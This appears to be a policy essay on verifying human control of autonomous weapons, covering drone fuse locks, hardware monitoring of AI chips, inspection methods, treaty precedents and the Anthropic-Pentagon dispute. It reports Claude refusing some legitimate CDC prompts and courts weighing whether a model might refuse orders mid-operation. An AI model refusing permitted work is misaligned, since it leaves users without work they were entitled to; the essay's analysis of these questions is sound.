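A lock can block an unauthorized attack before it happens. Many American nuclear weapons have locks called permissive action links, which the United States began to install in the 1960s. The people holding the weapon can't arm it without a code that someone else keeps, and repeated wrong guesses disable it. Stealing the weapon isn't enough to arm it, because the code isn't stored inside.

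A drone could have a similar lock on its fuse. The fuse wouldn't arm until it received an order signed with the operator's cryptographic key. The onboard software could look for targets but couldn't produce the signature. The operator could approve a target before the link failed, so the drone could still guide itself to the target in the final approach. The lock would be useful against theft, one of the ways an armed group might get thousands of effective drones.

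A lock does much less to reassure a rival, because the weapon's owner can get around it. A nuclear lock protects a government from its own crews and from thieves, but the government holds the codes. A drone's owner could likewise store the key on board, sign a thousand approvals in advance, or build another batch without locks.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider using hardware to monitor AI chips or enforce rules on them. A tamper-resistant processor beside the chip would either report what the chip was doing or block it from breaking an agreed rule, such as a requirement for a person in the loop. Reporting alone is weak, because the owner can switch it off on the first day of a war. Blocking would be stronger, but they call its use in weapons "still quite speculative". They don't know how to turn an arms control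 commitment into a rule that a chip can check, or how to stop a military from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins. Other states would also need to confirm that the chip was properly installed without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

Someone would also have to watch the factories. For AI chips in general, Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one in every thousand. If an attacker had slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. That level of supervision might be feasible for a few makers of expensive data-centre chips, but it is hard to imagine for the cheap processors in millions of drones.

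*Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would write orders and legal limits as software that the machine must obey even without a radio link. For some kinds of engagement, the machine could use force only if each designated officer's separate "legal interlock" returned an "allow". When the machine regained contact, it would send a record of its decisions. The proposal describes this as applying the commander's judgement to each engagement at the speed of the system, but a verdict at that speed must come from rules that someone approved earlier. The record could therefore contain an "allow" from two officers who had not seen the target. Its drone example is a fictional search and rescue exercise, and the proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

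### What inspectors can see from outside

Cold War negotiators faced a similar problem with missiles, because it was hard to tell from outside whether one carried a nuclear warhead. Several treaties therefore limited whole classes of missile, whatever they carried. Governments could do the same with drones by limiting their number, size, range or payload, regardless of their software. To prevent swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, they could ban all small armed drones, including those with a human pilot.

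Altmann agrees that a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify. Inspectors would look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. But about 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, and he says they won't give them up soon. At the time, he thought a ban on autonomous armed vehicles was still possible because armies did not yet depend on weapons that search an area for targets. Ukraine's use of more than 10,000 Hornets in three months suggests that at least one army now depends on such weapons.

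Limits on visible features work much better for large drones than for small ones. A drone with a ten-metre wingspan needs a runway or a launcher, and satellites can photograph it. Inspectors could count such drones at bases and compare them with declared photographs and weights, as European states did with tanks and artillery after the Cold War. Workshops make small drones by the million, and attaching a grenade can turn a civilian quadcopter into a weapon.

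Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, said that verification should catch a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the cheater any benefit from it. By that test, Aguirre's shipping container of 200,000 small drones is close to the worst case. No satellite could pick it out from millions of others. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding the factory, the purchases of explosives or the training exercises.

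In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann argued that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. They also claimed, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, that routine inspections and national intelligence should reveal any violation large enough to threaten another state's security. This now seems too optimistic, because a military can openly test a swarm with people approving its attacks, run the autonomous version in simulation, and switch to it later.

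*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers and letting inspectors interview staff, partly because people can answer questions about loosely worded promises that sensors can't. The proposal concerns AI laboratories, but a drone crew would also know whether it chose its targets. However, few soldiers would dare to tell an inspector if their country imprisoned them for it.

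States can also regulate behaviour that others can observe. Suppose rival navies agreed to keep armed drones at least 20 kilometres from each other's missile submarines and warships. Radar on both sides could detect many violations, and nobody would need to know whether a person or a program was steering. This rule would do more to prevent an accidental war than an audit conducted months later. It wouldn't help with nuclear command, where no rival can see whether a president's advisers relied on a model.

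### What could states check now?

The methods differ in how much a government would have to reveal and in how soon they could be working.

| Method | What it could establish | What the state reveals | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites, wreckage and public footage | Large drones, major exercises and suspicious attacks | Nothing voluntarily | In use |
| Declarations and visits to bases | Numbers, size and payload of larger drones | Its inventory and some of its bases | Could start soon, with methods from past treaties |
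| Sealed records | Whether the station recorded an order before a sampled attack | Old video and logs of that attack | Needs development and trials |
| Inspection of the firing system | Whether a weapon required approval on the day of the visit | Part of its design and code | Needs redesigned weapons |
| Locks built into chips | Whether a weapon can attack without a key | Its design and production | Speculative |

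Nothing in the table could show that a country has no autonomous weapons. The commission's verdict still holds for capability, despite the proposals of 2025 and 2026. Checking past attacks is more feasible because existing software can calculate and store the hashes, but it still needs tested equipment, a trusted organisation to hold the deposits, and governments willing to open their files.

Governments will also disagree about how much doubt they can accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not seismologists' calculations. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Governments that insist on certainty about autonomous weapons could likewise end up with rules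 only for the drones that are easiest to count.

A government could voluntarily start depositing hashes before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold them as a confidence-building measure and later confirm that a recording was authentic. Ukraine says that people choose the targets of its interceptor drones. It could, for instance, deposit hashes of its recordings of those engagements with a neutral state now and release some of the recordings after the war.

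## What would make governments and suppliers obey the rule?

Ukraine has little reason to deposit sealed records of its attacks unless it benefits when other governments believe it. A rule on human control raises the same issue, because a government that obeys it gives up some military advantage for a benefit that depends partly on what its rivals do. Better verification makes cheating riskier, but a government that expects to gain enough may still cheat.

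### When cheating pays

Suppose two rival states have promised that a person will approve each target. Each can keep the promise or secretly let its weapons attack without approval. The table shows invented scores for how good each outcome is for two kinds of state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| What the rival does | Tempted state obeys | Tempted state cheats | Cautious state obeys | Cautious state cheats |
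| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cheats | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The tempted state does better by cheating, whatever its rival does. If both states are tempted, both cheat and each scores 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had obeyed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The cautious state faces an assurance game. It would rather nobody had these weapons, perhaps because it fears an accidental war, and it cheats only to avoid being the one state that obeys. If *p* is the chance that its rival obeys, obeying is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and cheating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so it should obey whenever *p* is above one half.

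Two cautious states mainly need evidence about each other, and declarations, visits and sealed records might provide enough. A tempted state needs a penalty to deter it. It gains 1 point by cheating, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must be more than 1. If that chance is 10%, the penalty must be more than 10 points, which is over three times the gap between the best and worst outcomes in the table. A rival could also retaliate by cheating in later years, and the tempted state would lose a point each year. Two years of retaliation would outweigh one year's gain, but only if the rival noticed the cheating.

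A government's behaviour shows better than its speeches whether it is cautious or plans to cheat, since a cheat would also praise restraint. A cautious state might hold back even when nobody could tell, or accept random audits that would be dangerous for a cheat. How much its commanders would lose by obeying also matters.

What would make governments obey the rule probably depends on the weapon. Few governments would gain an advantage by letting a machine launch nuclear weapons when their rivals don't, although Soviet leaders came close to thinking they would when they feared losing the ability to retaliate. Armies would also lose fairly little at short range from a ban on weapons that hunt people. Long-range drones such as the Hornet are a much harder case. Ukraine gains from a drone that finds its own targets whether or not Russia has one, so evidence of Russian restraint might not persuade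 Ukraine to give it up. War can also tempt a previously cautious state to break the rule.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, but it then expanded its weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

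The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. The Nixon administration thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so it gave up almost nothing by joining the treaty. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If they believed this, even a cautious Soviet Union might have cheated, and inspections could have helped by correcting that belief.

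Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, is the most worrying precedent for autonomous weapons. A fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, just as software that recognises people can guide a rescue drone or an armed one. Hiding the military version of that software would also take far fewer people than Biopreparat employed, so there would be fewer potential defectors. But regular use of autonomous drones would be easier to detect because it would leave wreckage and witnesses, whereas the Soviet Union never used most of the weapons it made.

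Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, check declared factories and stockpiles. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Most governments had limited use for these weapons, because soldiers with masks and suits can survive them and explosives are often more effective.

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013. It joined within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017, and chlorine several times. Russia blocked an extension of the investigators' mandate. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base, but chlorine attacks continued. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's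 voting rights.

So investigators detected the violations, but the penalties didn't stop them. The same could happen with autonomous weapons if the violator had a powerful ally. Even if sealed records showed that nobody had approved an attack, the Security Council might do nothing.

Destroying stockpiles doesn't carry over well, because software can't be collected and destroyed like barrels of chemicals. But the chemical treaty's approach to civilian uses is useful. It bans toxic chemicals unless they are for permitted purposes and in suitable types and quantities, so a waterworks can legally use chlorine but an army can't put it in a bomb. A weapons treaty could likewise allow recognition software but ban using it to select people for attack. Inspectors could then ask why an army needed 200,000 small explosive drones with software that recognises people. Syria's use of chlorine as a weapon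 shows the limit of this approach, since a government can always turn a permitted supply to a forbidden use.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. China was already offering one for sale, and the United States cancelled a similar project at about the same time. The protocol has no inspectors, but no army is known to have used such weapons widely since.

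Campaigners often cite the protocol as proof that governments can ban a weapon before armies depend on it. It is partly too late to do that for autonomous weapons, because Ukraine already relies on its Hornets. The laser ban also took little away from armies. They could still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and disable sensors, and their soldiers could still shoot enemies they might otherwise have blinded.

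The laser protocol is most comparable to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because armies that gave those up could still have a pilot choose the target. The protocol defines the banned weapon by what it is designed to do, which made agreement easier because every other use of lasers was protected. A drone maker could exploit a similar definition by saying that its product was designed to find vehicles and that its ability to recognise drivers was incidental.

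The 1997 landmine treaty, which more than 160 states have joined, also has no permanent inspectorate and relies largely on its members' reports. Members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade almost disappeared. The United States never joined but used hardly any anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War. Most members did not expect to be invaded, so they lost little by giving up mines, and photographs of maimed children made mines embarrassing to own.

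Russia did not join either, and it laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The treaty does not let a state at war leave until the fighting ends, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for.

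The five states kept their promise for years, while the threat seemed remote. They changed course after watching a neighbour fight an army that had made no such promise. They withdrew after public debate and with six months' notice, rather than secretly breaking the treaty. Autonomous drones are probably more useful to a threatened country than mines are, so a treaty restricting them that Russia did not join would probably lose the same members, or never gain them.

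How well these bans worked depended more on how much governments thought they were giving up than on inspectors. States kept the laser ban without inspectors, and Syria broke the chemical ban despite them. This favours narrow rules for autonomous weapons, especially on nuclear command and on weapons that target people, over a general rule that states under threat would soon want to abandon.

### Reviews, laws and prosecutions

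Governments can act without waiting for a new treaty. Members of Additional Protocol I already have to review whether international law would forbid a new weapon. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but carries out similar reviews as a matter of policy. A reviewer could refuse to clear a drone until its makers added a time limit, or clear it only for use at sea.

But the reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon, and they seldom publish their findings. They also apply the law as it stands, so they can't insist on human approval unless a rule requires it. In 1988 a US Army legal review concluded that using lasers to blind enemy soldiers would be lawful. Seven years later governments banned laser weapons designed for that purpose.

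Domestic law can give governments and suppliers a reason to obey, but American law on autonomous weapons mostly just requires the Pentagon to report to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the defense secretary must tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and explain why it was made. The Pentagon must also report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports could alert Congress to a weapon it wanted to stop. Some members have introduced bills on the Pentagon's use of AI models and how reliable the models must be, but Congress has not passed a law on either.

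A ministry could also refuse to buy drones that keep no record of who approved each attack, and manufacturers would probably add record-keeping to keep the customer. But a new minister can reverse a purchasing rule as easily as an earlier one made it.

Export controls work best on finished weapons. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty must refuse a sale if they know that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. But Russia and the United States are not members, and a seller can avoid learning what the buyer intends. Another set of controls, the Missile Technology Control Regime, is strictest on drones and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, but a drone built to kill one person needs to carry far less.

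Parts are harder to control. Ukrainian investigators have repeatedly found Western chips in Russian drones despite sanctions, because many are ordinary commercial products that pass through several dealers. A complete drone, the Kargu-2, also reached Libya despite a UN arms embargo. A government could still make a massacre harder by controlling sales of complete swarms, with their launchers, explosives and software, since few armed groups could assemble these themselves.

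Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court generally have to prove intent and knowledge. If a commander used a careless target profile when sending a swarm into a town, the prosecutor would have to show that the commander meant to hit civilians or knew that the harm would be clearly excessive. Carelessness would usually not be enough. Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States are not members of the court, and it can't arrest people whose governments protect them.

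A country could make prosecution easier by making it a crime to launch a weapon without a recorded approval, or to disable the lock that requires one. A prosecutor would then not have to prove what the accused officer expected the weapon to do. The chemical weapons and landmine treaties already require members to make violations a crime under national law, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same. Such laws would not restrain a government that had ordered the violation itself.

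### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier can also refuse to sell its product for certain uses. Anthropic, the American developer of the language model Claude, tried to do this with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

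The Pentagon accepted those terms at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to make Claude available "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on warfare and surveillance.

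Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the limit on weapons by saying that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, not from second-guessing military operations, and offered to help it switch to another supplier. Anthropic also gave a moral reason, saying that giving up these limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

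The Pentagon objected to a private company having a say in lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked this complaint to the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

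The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing mainly about who decides how Claude may be used.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws,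 and Anthropic sued in two courts.

### Two courts, two answers

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
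| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the exclusion, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The government had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason not to trust it. Lin was also unconvinced that officials feared sabotage. A few days before declaring the company a danger, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential to national security. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

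In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", since Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its restrictions through Claude's training. The judges did not dispute the California court's reading of the older law or suggest that Anthropic had acted maliciously. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government only had to show that its assessment was reasonable, and that the judges resolved ambiguities in its favour because national security was at stake.

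The courts also emphasised different facts about what Anthropic could do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the limits in the military contract were only written terms. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the department was running it. The appeals court focused on future versions, because Anthropic shapes each new model by training it and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

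Both descriptions can be true. A copy of Claude that has passed its tests won't later start refusing orders because Anthropic disapproves, but next year's version might refuse requests that this year's accepts. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. There was some evidence that Claude could refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version rejected some of its prompts. Anthropic fixed the problem, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out in criticising the appeals court's use of such refusals.

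Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the other words around it, and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion or deception, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major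 cases since 2018. The California injunction stands, but the exclusion under the 2018 law also remains in force, so National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating the exclusion as binding.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said at the time that the agreement let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but did not allow the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

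Anthropic set its own limit, which applied whatever the Pentagon's policy was, whereas OpenAI's depends on what the law and that policy require. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target, so OpenAI's limit may exclude very little. OpenAI said that the contract referred to the rules as they stood when it was signed, which would offer some protection if the Pentagon later relaxed them. Amodei, whose company had lost the business that OpenAI had just won, called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

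OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. The cloud restriction may do more for human control than the clause about weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a data centre.

But these arrangements seem to give OpenAI more practical power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic had. Under the appeals court's reasoning, that power could count as a supply chain risk. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, says the ruling could even cover ordinary commercial features, such as a developer's ability to push software updates. Any supplier with technical safeguards therefore depends to some extent on the Pentagon's goodwill.

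### Can a supplier hold the line, and should it?

A single supplier can't do much to keep people in control of weapons. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic also could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have learned of a violation.

Many autonomous weapons don't need a product like Claude. The cheap module that steers a Ukrainian drone into its target runs only a small image-recognition program. Restrictions on large language models matter more for software that plans attacks or ranks targets, and perhaps for software that coordinates swarms. Drone makers are the companies that could do most to limit small drones, but they have less reason to turn away their main customers.

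The leading AI developers would have much more influence if they all kept the same limit. Some of their employees seem to want that, and staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But each company has an incentive to drop the limit, because it can then win the contracts that the others refuse. The appeals court's ruling strengthens that incentive, because a company that keeps the limit can now lose much of its business with defence contractors as well as the contract itself.

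Some people object to suppliers having this influence. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, thinks a company should be free to criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what will work. There is also a democratic objection, that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Another company could use the same power to stop an army from defending an ally.

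These objections are strongest against a supplier that can step in during an operation. The phone call Michael described would have been a poor form of human control. The person answering would probably have known less than the commander about the target and the danger to troops, and might have had only minutes to decide.

These arguments are much weaker against limits that both sides agree on before the sale. A company that makes brakes can refuse to guarantee them above a certain speed without claiming control of the car. Anthropic knew how Claude failed in tests, and if it thought the model was unfit to choose whom to kill, keeping quiet would have been irresponsible. The Pentagon could then accept the limit or buy from someone else. Punishing the company for stating the limit gives other suppliers a reason to hide their products' weaknesses.

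A limit based on reliability may not last, though. If a future Claude recognised targets better than soldiers do, Anthropic would lose its practical reason for refusing, but two automated forces could still start a war by accident. Competitors can also supply what one company refuses to. A law could avoid that problem by requiring human approval for specified kinds of attack, whichever company supplied the software. Voters could then hold Congress responsible for which kinds of attack it specified.
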